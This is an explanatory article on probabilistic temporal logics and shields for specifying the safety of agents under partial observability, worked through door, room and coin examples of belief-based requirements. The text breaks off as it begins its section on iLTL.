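# Probabilistic temporal logics for specifying the safety of agents under partial observability

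## What are beliefs, temporal logics and shields?

Probabilistic temporal logics are formal languages for stating requirements on systems that act over time and are subject to chance. A typical requirement is that the probability of a crash within ten steps be at most 5%. Engineers write such requirements for robots, vehicles and learning agents, and software checks a mathematical model of the system against them. Checking them is harder when the agent cannot observe the true state of its world. A robot with a noisy camera may be one metre from a wall or three, and its images may never show which. It can still assign a probability to each distance, and it must base its actions on those probabilities alone.

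### Hidden states and beliefs

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the example of a robot on a small grid. When the robot tries to move east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, or a strategy in much of the verification literature.

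In an MDP, the agent always sees which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a finite set of observations and an observation function Z, where Z(o | a, s′) is the probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses this form. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead attach one fixed observation to each state. This loses no generality, because any POMDP of the first form can be converted to an equivalent one of the second that is only polynomially larger.

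A policy for a POMDP can use only what the agent has done and observed, so it must treat two runs with the same actions and observations alike, even if their hidden states differ. A policy that remembers this history can do better than one that responds only to the current observation. In a version of the grid where two cells look the same, Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that a robot with one fixed response to that appearance has no chance of reaching its goal without entering the hazard. A robot that goes east twice and then south can do so, because the second move east makes the robot more likely to be in the right cell before it turns.

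An agent's history grows with every step, so instead of storing all of it, the agent can keep a summary of fixed size called the belief, b. The probability that the current state is s, given all the actions and observations so far, is b(s), and the total probability of a set of states U is b(U). Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent with a correctly computed belief would learn nothing more about the current state from further details of its past. They also considered keeping only the most probable state, but found this insufficient in general because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. For example, a lost robot may do better to read a map or search for a landmark than to keep going.

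Bayes' rule gives the update. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief is

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of arriving in s′, without taking the new observation into account. The factor Z weights that prediction by how likely the observation would be in s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

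### A door and an unreliable sensor

As an example, an agent stands in front of a door that is clear with probability 0.8 and blocked otherwise. The door's state does not change. The agent has three actions: look, go and stop. Looking gives a reading of "clear" or "blocked" that is right 90% of the time in either state, and errors are independent between looks. Going takes the agent through the door if it is clear and causes a crash if it is blocked. Stopping ends the attempt with the agent still outside.

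The door doesn't change, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the weighting step updates it. Suppose the agent looks once and reads "clear". The weight for a clear door is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the weight for a blocked door is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. These sum to 0.74, so the probability of a clear door rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or 0.973. The other cases work the same way.

| Readings so far | Weight of "door clear" | Weight of "door blocked" | b(clear) |
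|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| one "clear" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.973 |
| one "blocked" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.308 |
| one of each, in either order | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.8 |
| two "clear" | 0.648 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the door is clear. Each "clear" reading multiplies those odds by nine, and each "blocked" reading divides them by nine. One reading of each kind therefore returns the belief to its starting value, and the belief depends only on the difference between the number of "clear" and "blocked" readings.

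When the state can change, the prediction step can change the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. The agent initially assigns probability one third to each non-goal cell. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Not seeing the goal the second time makes the fourth cell more likely, because the agent would probably have reached the goal if it had been in the second cell.

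The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability, so it is a cruder summary than the belief itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses it because an agent can update it knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. But the support can stay the same while the belief changes a great deal. In the row of cells, the support consists of the three ordinary cells throughout. At the door, it is {clear, blocked} before the first look and after every look, because a sensor that can err in both directions never rules out either state.

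The agent can always compute its own belief, so beliefs can serve as the states of a fully observable decision process, the belief MDP. Each possible observation leads to a successor belief. From the initial belief at the door, looking leads to b(clear) = 0.973 with probability 0.74 and to b(clear) = 0.308 with probability 0.26. This removes the hidden state from the problem but makes the state space much larger, because even two hidden states allow uncountably many beliefs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that verification of POMDPs is undecidable for core requirements with no time limit, such as a bound on the probability of ever crashing, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Any mistake in the model also carries over to the belief MDP, since the computed beliefs match the true probabilities only if T and Z are correct.

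### Formulas about runs, and about their probability

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, expresses requirements on a single run, an infinite sequence of states. Runs that stop fit the same mould: Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a program that terminates as one that repeats its final state for ever. The simplest formulas are state predicates, conditions such as "crash" that are true or false in each state. LTL combines them with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

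- *next* φ (written X φ): φ holds at the following step.
- φ *until* ψ (φ U ψ): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- *eventually* φ (F φ): φ holds now or at some later step.
- *always* φ (G φ): φ holds now and at every later step.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never holds. "Until", "eventually" and "always" can each take a step limit, as in "eventually within 10 steps".

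Temporal operators can be nested, as in the formula G(req → F ack) from Kupferman's *Variations on Safety*, which requires that an acknowledgement eventually follow every request. For the door, the obvious requirement is "always not crash". One might also want "the agent has not gone, until it has had a 'clear' reading". Because *until* also requires the "clear" reading to arrive at some point, an agent that looks once, gets "blocked" and stops violates this formula even though it has done nothing dangerous.

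Once chance enters, an agent with a fixed policy can produce many different runs, some of which satisfy a formula while others do not. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, has an operator P for this. Take

P≤0.05 [eventually within 10 steps, crash]

It means that the probability of a crash within the next ten steps is at most 0.05. The part in brackets is a temporal formula, which is either true or false of each run. The operator adds up the probability of all the runs that satisfy the formula and compares the total with the bound. In this kind of requirement, the bound is the risk limit λ, the largest allowed probability of reaching an unsafe state.

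Whether the formula holds depends on the policy. An agent that goes through the door at once crashes with probability 0.2, four times the limit. An agent that looks once, then goes through if the reading is "clear" and stops if it is "blocked", crashes only if the door is blocked and the reading is wrong, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore separate verification from synthesis. Verification means checking whether the bound holds under every policy the agent might follow, which it does not in this example. Synthesis means finding a policy under which the bound holds, such as looking once before deciding.

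Both logics, in their standard form, build formulas from conditions on the state of the world. Logics for partial observability add belief predicates, such as "the probability that the door is blocked is at most 0.05".

### Safety properties and shields

In verification, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one that rules out some bad event that happens at an identifiable point and that nothing later can repair. More exactly, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning whose continuations all violate it too. Kupferman calls such a beginning a "bad prefix". For "always not crash", any run up to and including a crash is a bad prefix. Safety properties can also concern the order and timing of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve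 that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

The counterpart is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate because the good event it requires might still happen. Termination is an example. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The *until* formula for the door splits into the safety property "no going before a 'clear' reading" and the liveness property "a 'clear' reading eventually comes". Adding a deadline turns the liveness part into a safety property, because "a 'clear' reading comes within ten steps" is violated once ten steps pass without one.

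A bound on probability is harder to fit into this scheme. One crash is a bad prefix for "always not crash", but it does not refute a claim that crashes have probability at most 0.05. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bound applies to the whole tree of possible runs, while a device monitoring the agent observes only one path through it.

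Such a device is a shield if it can also intervene by filtering the agent's actions. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and may well try harmful actions. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Either kind needs a model of the relevant part of the world, but not of how the agent makes its choices. The shield also has to plan ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car is heading for a cliff, and braking in the last metre would be too late. The shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid going over the edge.

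With full observability, a shield can look up the current state and return the allowed actions. Under partial observability, it must rely on the history of actions and observations. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore defines a shield as a map from these histories to sets of allowed actions. In operation, the shield can keep a running summary of the history, such as the belief, instead of storing the history itself.

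At the door, a simple shield of this kind would always allow looking and stopping, but would allow going only when b(clear) is at least 0.95. This number is the belief threshold, β. The shield allows an action only if, under the agent's belief, the action is safe with probability at least β. At the start, b(clear) is 0.8, so the shield blocks going. After a single "clear" reading, the shield allows it. After a "blocked" reading, the agent needs two "clear" readings in a row, one to get back to 0.8 and another to reach 0.973. The agent is never stuck (left with no allowed action), because it can always stop. A higher threshold makes the shield less permissive, so it blocks more. At β = 0.98 the agent needs two more "clear" readings than "blocked" ones before it may go, and at β = 0.999 it needs three more.

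## Why put safety requirements on beliefs rather than on the world?

Safety requirements often limit "the chance of a crash." Under partial observability, this can mean either the probability, calculated at the start, that a run ever reaches danger, or the probability of danger under the agent's own belief at some step during the run. A policy can keep one of these below a limit while the other exceeds it.

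### Two limits at the same door

In the earlier door example, an agent that looks once and goes only if the reading is "clear" crashes with probability 0.02. But whenever it goes, its belief that the door is blocked is 0.027. The policy therefore satisfies a limit of 0.025 on the probability of a crash over all runs, although it violates the same limit on the agent's belief. In the other 26% of runs, the agent stops and there is no risk. These runs lower the average to 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.02, but they don't reduce the risk when the agent goes.

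A limit on belief can also allow a trip that a limit on the overall probability of a crash forbids. Suppose the agent must go through three such doors in turn and has one "clear" reading for each. Its belief that any given door is blocked is 0.027, so a limit of 0.05 on that belief allows every move. The probability of a crash somewhere along the way is 1 − 0.973³, or about 0.079, so a limit of 0.05 on the whole trip forbids it.

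The sentence "x should be positive with at least 95% probability" can describe a requirement on beliefs or on runs. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) encodes it as a condition that the belief must meet at every step. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) defines safety as a limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states, then uses belief states to check it, either at one chosen time or for all time. Whether a check on beliefs answers a question about runs depends on how the probability in the belief relates to the probability over runs.

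### From beliefs to risk

Let U be the set of unsafe states and δ the largest value of b(U) that a requirement allows. Fix a policy and a time t. Each history h of actions and observations up to time t has some probability Pr(h). If the model is correct, the belief after h, written bₕ, gives the true probability of each state among the runs with that history. Adding up over histories gives

Pr(sₜ ∈ U) = Σₕ Pr(h) · Pr(sₜ ∈ U | h) = Σₕ Pr(h) · bₕ(U)

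The probability of being in U at time t is therefore the average of b(U) over the histories the agent might have by then. In the door example, the belief in "blocked" after one look is 0.027 with probability 0.74 and 0.692 with probability 0.26. The average is 0.2, the same as before the look. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if b(U) is at most δ after every history, the risk at time t is also at most δ.

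Most requirements cover a stretch of time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If every belief gives U a probability of at most δ, the probability of ever being in U over N steps is therefore at most Nδ. For a risk limit of 0.05, a cap of 0.005 on every belief is enough over ten steps, and a cap of 0.0005 is enough over a hundred. These caps are often stricter than necessary, because the sum counts a run that stays in U for five steps five times.

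A fixed limit on the risk of a whole run, which the planning literature calls a chance constraint, leaves less risk for each step as the horizon grows. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, count this as a defect. A fixed cap on beliefs stays the same at any horizon, but only because it lets the total risk grow. Robot designers have used both approaches. The controller in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of overlapping an obstacle separately at each planned time step. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, regard such "pointwise-in-time" guarantees as a key limitation of earlier belief-based safety filters, and designed theirs to cover a whole finite horizon.

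The averaging argument also works for the moments when an agent acts, which is when a shield intervenes. Zamir and Moses (2020) proved in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that an agent's average belief in a condition when it takes an action equals the probability that the condition holds, given that the agent takes the action. So if the belief is at least p every time the agent takes the action, the condition holds at those times with probability at least p. The theorem assumes that the action happens at most once per run, which one can arrange by numbering repeated actions. It also assumes that, given what the agent has observed, the condition doesn't depend on whether the agent takes the action. This second assumption fails if, for example, an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions and the condition is "the agent is not taking the first action". Just before the toss, the agent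 gives the condition a probability of one half, but it is false every time the agent takes the first action. Conditions settled by the past, such as whether a door is blocked, don't cause this problem.

### Low risk despite a high belief in danger

The reverse implication does not hold. A small average can include some large values, so a policy with low overall risk may still sometimes have the agent act when its belief in danger is high.

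Zamir and Moses illustrate this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who should fire at the same moment. If Alice's instructions are to fire, she sends Bob two messages, each of which is lost with probability 0.1. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he sends back a "yes" or a "no", which is also lost with probability 0.1. Alice fires regardless of what she hears. The requirement is that both fire with probability at least 0.95, given that Alice fires.

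| What Alice hears | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "no" | 0.009 | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 0.99, so the protocol easily meets the requirement. But in nine runs out of a thousand, Alice fires while certain that Bob will not. A limit on runs permits this because it is rare, whereas a limit on her belief would forbid it with little downside. If she does not fire after a "no", the probability that both fire, given that she fires, rises to 0.99899.

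In other cases, a limit on beliefs stops the agent from acting far more often than a limit on risk would. Zamir and Moses describe a construction that shows this for any threshold. For example, suppose conditions are good with probability 0.95, and the agent receives one message before acting. In 99% of runs the message is an ordinary one, and in the other 1% it is a special one that only good conditions can produce. After the ordinary message, the agent's belief that conditions are good is 0.94 / 0.99, or 0.9495. An agent that always acts does so in good conditions 95% of the time, which exactly meets a risk limit of 0.05. A shield with a belief threshold of 0.95 would block it in 99% of runs, because its belief after the ordinary message is slightly below the threshold. Making the special message rarer brings the share of blocked runs as close to 100% as one likes.

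A weaker converse holds. If the risk at time t is at most λ, then b(U) at that time is at least c in at most a fraction λ/c of runs, because otherwise its average would exceed λ. For example, with a risk of 0.01, the belief in danger can reach 0.1 in at most one run in ten. Zamir and Moses give the equivalent result for actions and say that the agent must "probably approximately know" that the condition holds.

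Zhitnikov and Indelman object to averaging the probability of safety over possible observations. In their example, an action can lead to three equally likely observations, after which the agent's probability of being safe would be 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0 respectively. The average is 0.7, so the action satisfies a requirement of at least 0.7, although one of the three beliefs is, in their words, "extremely unsafe". They prefer to count how many of the possible beliefs are acceptable. Only two of the three are, so the action fails if every belief must pass.

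But the example also shows a weakness in their alternative. If the agent took the same action with its sensor switched off, its belief would be 0.7 in every case, and the action would pass. The danger in the world is the same either way, and the agent with the working sensor is better placed to respond to it. A cap on beliefs after each observation can therefore reject an action just because the agent will learn more about its result.

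### When the agent sees the crash

This problem becomes severe if the agent can tell when it has crashed, as many robots can. Let U now be the set of crashed states. An observation that occurs only in those states gives b(U) = 1 by Bayes' rule. Suppose we require "always b(U) ≤ δ" to hold with probability one, for some δ below one. If a policy crashes with probability q, then b(U) exceeds δ with at least that probability, so the policy fails unless q is zero. Caps of 0.5 and 0.001 therefore rule out the same policies, and δ, which was supposed to set the tolerated risk, has no effect. At the door, no series of readings rules out that it is blocked, so only policies that never go meet the requirement.

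To avoid this, the requirement has to refer to the belief after the agent has chosen an action and before it sees the outcome. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, call this the propagated belief. It is written b⁻ and results from the belief update's prediction step, before the weighting by the observation. For an agent that is about to go after a single "clear" reading, b⁻(U) is 0.027. The cap applies to this value, not to the later belief in "crashed", which becomes one or zero once the agent has crashed or has not. The shield from the door example already works this way, because it checks b(clear) before it lets the agent go. Its belief threshold β caps the predicted probability of a crash at 1 − β.

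The propagated belief is the average of the beliefs that can follow it, by the same argument as before. If it exceeds δ, at least one possible observation must lead to a belief above δ. The reverse is not true, because the belief jumps to one after a crash even if the propagated belief was below δ. In their 2024 planner, Zhitnikov and Indelman cap the belief both before and after the observation. The planner examines only a sample of the observations that could follow an action, but the propagated belief averages over all of them. When the sample is small, they expect more collisions without the cap on the propagated belief. However, if the sensors in such a model reported every collision, the cap on the belief after the observation would again forbid all risk.

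Zhitnikov and Indelman reason that a robot that is still operating cannot have crashed earlier, so before each update they discard the part of the belief that lies in unsafe states. The probability of unsafe states in the next propagated belief is then the risk of the next action alone. The union bound also applies to these risks, so if each of N actions has a risk of at most δ, the total risk is at most Nδ.

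Another option is to keep the cap on beliefs after the observation but require it to hold in most runs rather than all. Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2022 formulation allows this with a separate parameter, ε, by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every belief along the run is acceptable. When the agent always notices a crash, this comes close to an ordinary limit on runs. Looking once before deciding passes for any ε of at least 0.02, whatever δ is, because only a crash can push the belief in "crashed" above zero.

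### Requirements that only beliefs can state

So far, the belief has been a means of controlling what happens in the world. Some requirements are about the agent's information itself, and no condition on the hidden state can replace them.

*Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) describes a drone searching a grid for a target on the ground. Its sensor detects the target only when the target is below the drone or next to it, and even then reports only a quadrant. The task is to find the target, which the paper defines as reaching a belief that gives some single location a probability of at least c. The hidden state, which contains the positions of the drone and the target, can be the same whether or not the drone has worked out where the target is, so a condition on the hidden state can't express whether the drone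 has succeeded.

A belief predicate can also make the agent wait until it is sure enough. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) treats the statement that a robot is in a region as true only when the robot's belief assigns that region a probability above 1 − α. A robot that is already in the right place therefore hasn't finished its task until its belief passes that threshold.

*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) gives an example in which an agent's belief determines both how long it waits and what it does next. The agent watches repeated flips of one of three coins, which land heads with different probabilities, and must eventually say which coin it is. The rule is to choose the most likely coin once the entropy of the belief is low enough. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one outcome is certain. Suppose the coins land heads with probability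 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the agent initially considers them equally likely, so the entropy is 1.58 bits. If the threshold is 0.8 bits, three tails in a row are not enough, because they only reduce the entropy to 0.94 bits. A fourth tail reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the agent chooses the 0.25 coin, which now has a probability of 0.83 of being the one flipped.

POCTL*, an earlier logic for partially observable systems, can't express this rule. As Jones and colleagues explain, it can compare the probability of a set of runs with a fixed number, and that probability is a linear function of the belief. Entropy is not linear in the belief, so POCTL* can't express a limit on it. POCTL* also can't compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, which is necessary to pick the more likely coin.

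They also simulated a robot that searches two rooms for survivors with unreliable sensors and carries anyone it finds in danger to the other room. One version changed rooms on a fixed schedule, and the other did so once its uncertainty about the current room had fallen far enough. Over 250 trials, all survivors were safe at the end in 86% of runs with the schedule and 91.6% with the uncertainty rule. The average probability of satisfying the mission formula differed more, at 0.855 with the schedule and 0.992 with the uncertainty rule, but this measure favours the uncertainty rule by design because the formula required low entropy at the end.

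A specification doesn't always need a separate requirement to make an agent gather information. Vahs and colleagues point out that a robot that is too uncertain of its position can't guarantee that it will stay safe or confirm that it has reached its goal, so it has to find out more. In their hardware experiments, a robot that starts from an unknown position works out where it is by bumping into walls. In the door example, a risk limit of 0.05 on runs and the goal of getting through as often as possible are enough to make the agent look first, without any mention of its belief. An explicit belief predicate is needed when the information is itself the goal, or when the agent must have it before a particular step.

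### Is safety not a fact about the world?

The obvious objection to defining safety in terms of belief is that a door is blocked or clear whatever the agent believes, and a crash does the same damage however confident the agent was. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) rules out actions that "we 'believe'" will violate the safety constraint. Zhitnikov and Indelman likewise call an action dangerous if the agent believes it is dangerous. By that standard, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.027 to the door being blocked, goes through it and crashes has broken no rule.

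An agent can act only on what it has observed, so a requirement on the world implicitly constrains the agent's information too. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. The machine loses its connection to the bank and turns away Alice, who has plenty. The bank's rule concerns her account and does not mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid her without checking, it would also pay a customer with an empty account who looked the same to it, which would break the rule. Moses proves a general version, the knowledge of preconditions principle: if a condition must be true whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that it is true when it acts.

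The theorem on average beliefs extends this to requirements that tolerate some risk. If a requirement allows at most 3% of the agent's attempts to go through a door to end in a crash, then the agent's belief in "blocked" must average at most 0.03 over all its attempts. The agent with one "clear" reading satisfies this, and 2.7% of the doors it tries are blocked. No policy can avoid those crashes without giving up the other 97.3%, because the blocked and clear doors have given the agent identical readings.

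The objection still has some force. The theorem holds only if beliefs match real frequencies. With a wrong sensor model, an agent can stay within its cap at every step and still crash far more often than the cap would imply. The argument also justifies limiting only the average belief, whereas a shield with a threshold limits the belief on each occasion. Someone who cares only about the total number of crashes has no reason to want this stricter rule.

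Criminal courts apply the stricter rule. Zamir and Moses note that a judge may convict only when convinced beyond reasonable doubt, which can be read as a threshold on the judge's belief in each case. If a court only had to keep its overall rate of wrongful convictions low, it could convict some people on weak evidence as long as it was certain about enough of the others. That would be unfair to the people convicted on weak evidence, even if the overall rate were low. A limit on each belief makes similar sense for a robot when different people bear the risk on different occasions, such as when it carries one passenger after another.

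## Which logics can state requirements on beliefs?

Researchers have adapted LTL and PCTL to hidden states in several ways, which differ mainly in their atoms, the smallest conditions in a formula. In some logics, the atoms are still conditions on the world, and the belief affects only the probability of a run. In others, the atoms are conditions on the belief itself. These conditions range from simple inequalities, such as b(blocked) ≤ 0.05, to more complicated ones, such as limits on the belief's entropy.

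### PCTL at a belief

The smallest change to PCTL is to evaluate its operator P at a belief instead of a state. Suppose the agent follows a fixed plan, a rule that determines each action from what the agent observes from now on. Let Pr(φ | s) be the probability that a run starting in state s satisfies the temporal formula φ. If the agent has belief b, the run starts in s with probability b(s), so

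Pr(φ | b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(φ | s)

The belief b satisfies P≤λ [φ] if this sum is at most λ. Similarly, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) defines the probability that a POMDP satisfies an LTL formula under a given policy as the formula's probability at the initial belief.

The values Pr(φ | s) depend on the model, the plan and the formula, but not on b, so the sum is linear in the belief. In the door example, the plan "look once, go if the reading is 'clear', otherwise stop" leads to a crash with probability 0 if the door is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked, so the risk at belief b is 0.1 · b(blocked). The formula P≤0.05 [eventually crash] therefore holds exactly when b(blocked) is at most 0.5. It holds at the start, where b(blocked) is 0.2. It fails if the agent starts the same plan after one "blocked" reading, because b(blocked) is then 0.692 and the risk is 0.069. For a fixed plan, every formula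 of this kind divides the set of beliefs in two along a flat boundary.

The best achievable probability is not linear in the belief, because the best plan changes with the belief. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms that look the same, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other, and it gets only one try. Going left succeeds with probability b(left), and going right with probability b(right). The better plan succeeds with the larger of these probabilities, which is 0.5 when the agent considers both rooms equally likely. Averaging the best probabilities for the two states wrongly gives 1, because an agent that could see which room it was in would always get out.

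Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, define a logic for POMDPs that is a small part of PCTL. Its probability formulas have this syntax:

- formulas: φ ::= P⋈p [α U≤k α] | P⋈p [α U α]
- conditions: α ::= true | o | ¬α | α ∧ α

The vertical bar separates alternatives, ⋈ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, k is a step limit, and o is an observation. A policy satisfies P⋈p [ψ] if the total probability of the runs that satisfy ψ is within the bound. A second operator, R, bounds an expected cost or reward in the same way. The safety requirement from the first section becomes P≤0.05 [true U≤10 crash], if a crash produces its own observation.

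The only difference from the semantics of ordinary PCTL is that the policy may use only past actions and observations. This restriction can change the result a great deal. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) analyses a protocol in which a sender secretly picks a number from 1 to K, and a dishonest recipient tries to get the message while still being able to deny having received it. With K = 4, the recipient's best chance of success is 0.25. Making the secret number visible in the model raises it to 1.

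Each state in this model has one fixed observation, so all the states that the agent still considers possible share the current observation. Because the logic uses observations as atoms, the agent always knows whether an atom holds. However, the logic cannot refer to a danger that the agent passes through without noticing. A modeller could give the dangerous state its own observation, but the policy could then react to that observation, which would change the problem.

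### POCTL*: hidden states and observations together

Zhang, Hermanns and Jansen (2005), in *Logic and Model Checking for Hidden Markov Models*, keep the two apart. A hidden Markov model has hidden states that change at random and emit observations, but no actions. Their logic, POCTL*, has labels for the hidden states and a version of "next" that also refers to an observation. It has three kinds of formula:

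- state formulas: Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | ε
- path formulas: φ ::= Φ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xₒ φ | φ U≤n φ
- belief formulas: ε ::= P⋈p (φ) | ¬ε | ε ∧ ε

Here a is a label on a hidden state, and n is a step limit that may be infinite. A run satisfies Xₒ φ if its current observation is o and the run from the next step on satisfies φ. A set of observations in braces can replace o, as in X{heads} φ. A belief b satisfies P⋈p (φ) if the weighted sum Pr(φ | b) meets the bound ⋈ p.

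Hernández, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Marimba*, built a checker for POCTL* and applied it to a robot that hands objects to people. They fitted a model with four hidden states to data from 50 handovers. The observations were motor currents in two of the robot's fingers, grouped into 13 kinds. Their safety formula was

P<0.05 (hold ∧ X (not-hold ∨ pick-up))

The formula limits the probability that the robot, while holding the object, leaves that position without the user having grabbed it. All four states satisfied the formula, but this result is informative mainly for the state "robot hold", because the formula begins with that condition.

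Marimba lists the hidden states that satisfy a formula. A robot that cannot see its state instead needs the sum of the probabilities from each state, weighted by its belief. Another Marimba formula requires a certain pattern of four finger readings to have a probability above 0.88. That probability is 0.892 from the state "user grab" and below 0.008 from each of the other three states, so Marimba returns only "user grab". A belief satisfies the formula only if it gives "user grab" a probability of at least about 0.987. At 0.95, the formula fails even though the most likely state satisfies it.

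Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the logic to models with actions by requiring the bound to hold for every way of choosing actions. In their sketch, however, the choice can depend on the history of hidden states. A bound that holds for all such choices also holds for every policy that an agent without access to this history could follow. But the check can fail because of a policy that no real agent could carry out, such as the policy of the recipient who sees the secret number.

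### When one P stands inside another

Full PCTL lets one P operator contain another. In the grammar that *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) uses, the formulas on either side of "until" may themselves contain P. This allows requirements such as

P≥0.99 [always P≤0.05 [next crash]]

A sensible early-warning requirement for an agent that sees its state is that, with probability at least 0.99, it never enters a state where the probability of crashing at the next step is above 0.05.

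POCTL* allows belief formulas to be nested inside other formulas, so it has to define when a single hidden state satisfies a belief formula. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, state s satisfies the formula if the belief that gives s probability one satisfies it. The checking algorithm relies on this rule because it starts with the innermost formula, finds the states that satisfy it, gives them a new label, and replaces the formula with that label.

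Suppose the agent is at the door, has had one "clear" reading and is about to go. This example omits "always" for brevity. If the door is clear, the next step leads to a crash with probability 0, so the inner formula P≤0.05 [next crash] holds. If the door is blocked, the probability is 1 and the inner formula fails. The outer operator measures the probability that the door is clear, which is 0.973. This is below 0.99, so the whole formula fails, even though the agent's own probability of a crash is 0.027, well within the inner bound. Changing that bound to 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same result, because the crash probability is 0 or 1 in each case. If the inner formula is evaluated at the agent's belief instead, it is true, and so is the whole formula.

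The two readings are different requirements. The first concerns what an onlooker who could see the door would calculate. That is a legitimate requirement, but the agent can't base its actions on the inner formula because it can't tell whether the formula holds.

When the agent has a choice of plans, the first reading can also make a dangerous situation look safe. Take the two rooms again, and let the inner formula be "some plan leads out with probability at least 0.95". Each room satisfies it, because an agent that knew which room it was in would know which way to go. An algorithm that labels states one by one would therefore mark both rooms as safe, although the agent's chance of getting out is 0.5. Norman and colleagues describe a timed system with the same structure. The right waiting time depends on which of two indistinguishable locations the system is in. A controller that could tell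 them apart would always reach the target, but one that can't reaches it with probability at most 0.5.

Norman and colleagues leave nested operators out of their logic because they want one language for both verification and synthesis, and synthesis is much harder for nested formulas. In their paper on real-time systems, they add that their method of converting continuous time into whole-number steps does not work for nested properties.

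The second reading is simple to express for a hidden Markov model. At a belief b, the inner formula P≤0.05 (φ) means that Σₛ b(s) · Pr(φ | s) is at most 0.05. Since the values Pr(φ | s) are fixed, this is a linear inequality on b. A logic that has such inequalities as atoms can therefore require it at every step without nesting.

### iLTL: linear inequalities on the belief

Kwon and Agha (2004), in *Linear inequality ltl (iltl)*, introduced a logic of this kind. It keeps the operators of LTL and replaces state predicates with linear inequalities on a probability distribution. They designed it for Markov chains without observations, in which the distribution at one step completely determines the distribution at the next. Xuan and Wang apply it to the beliefs of a POMDP, with the syntax

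φ ::= true | ineq | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where each atom "ineq" has the form Σₛ p(s) · b(s) > c for fixed numbers p(s) and c. A formula is true or false of a belief path, the sequence of beliefs b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that the agent passes through. An atom holds if the first belief on the path satisfies the inequality, and the temporal operators then work as they do in LTL. Different observations lead to different belief paths, so a policy satisfies the formula with some probability.

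The basic safety formula is

always b(U) ≤ 0.05

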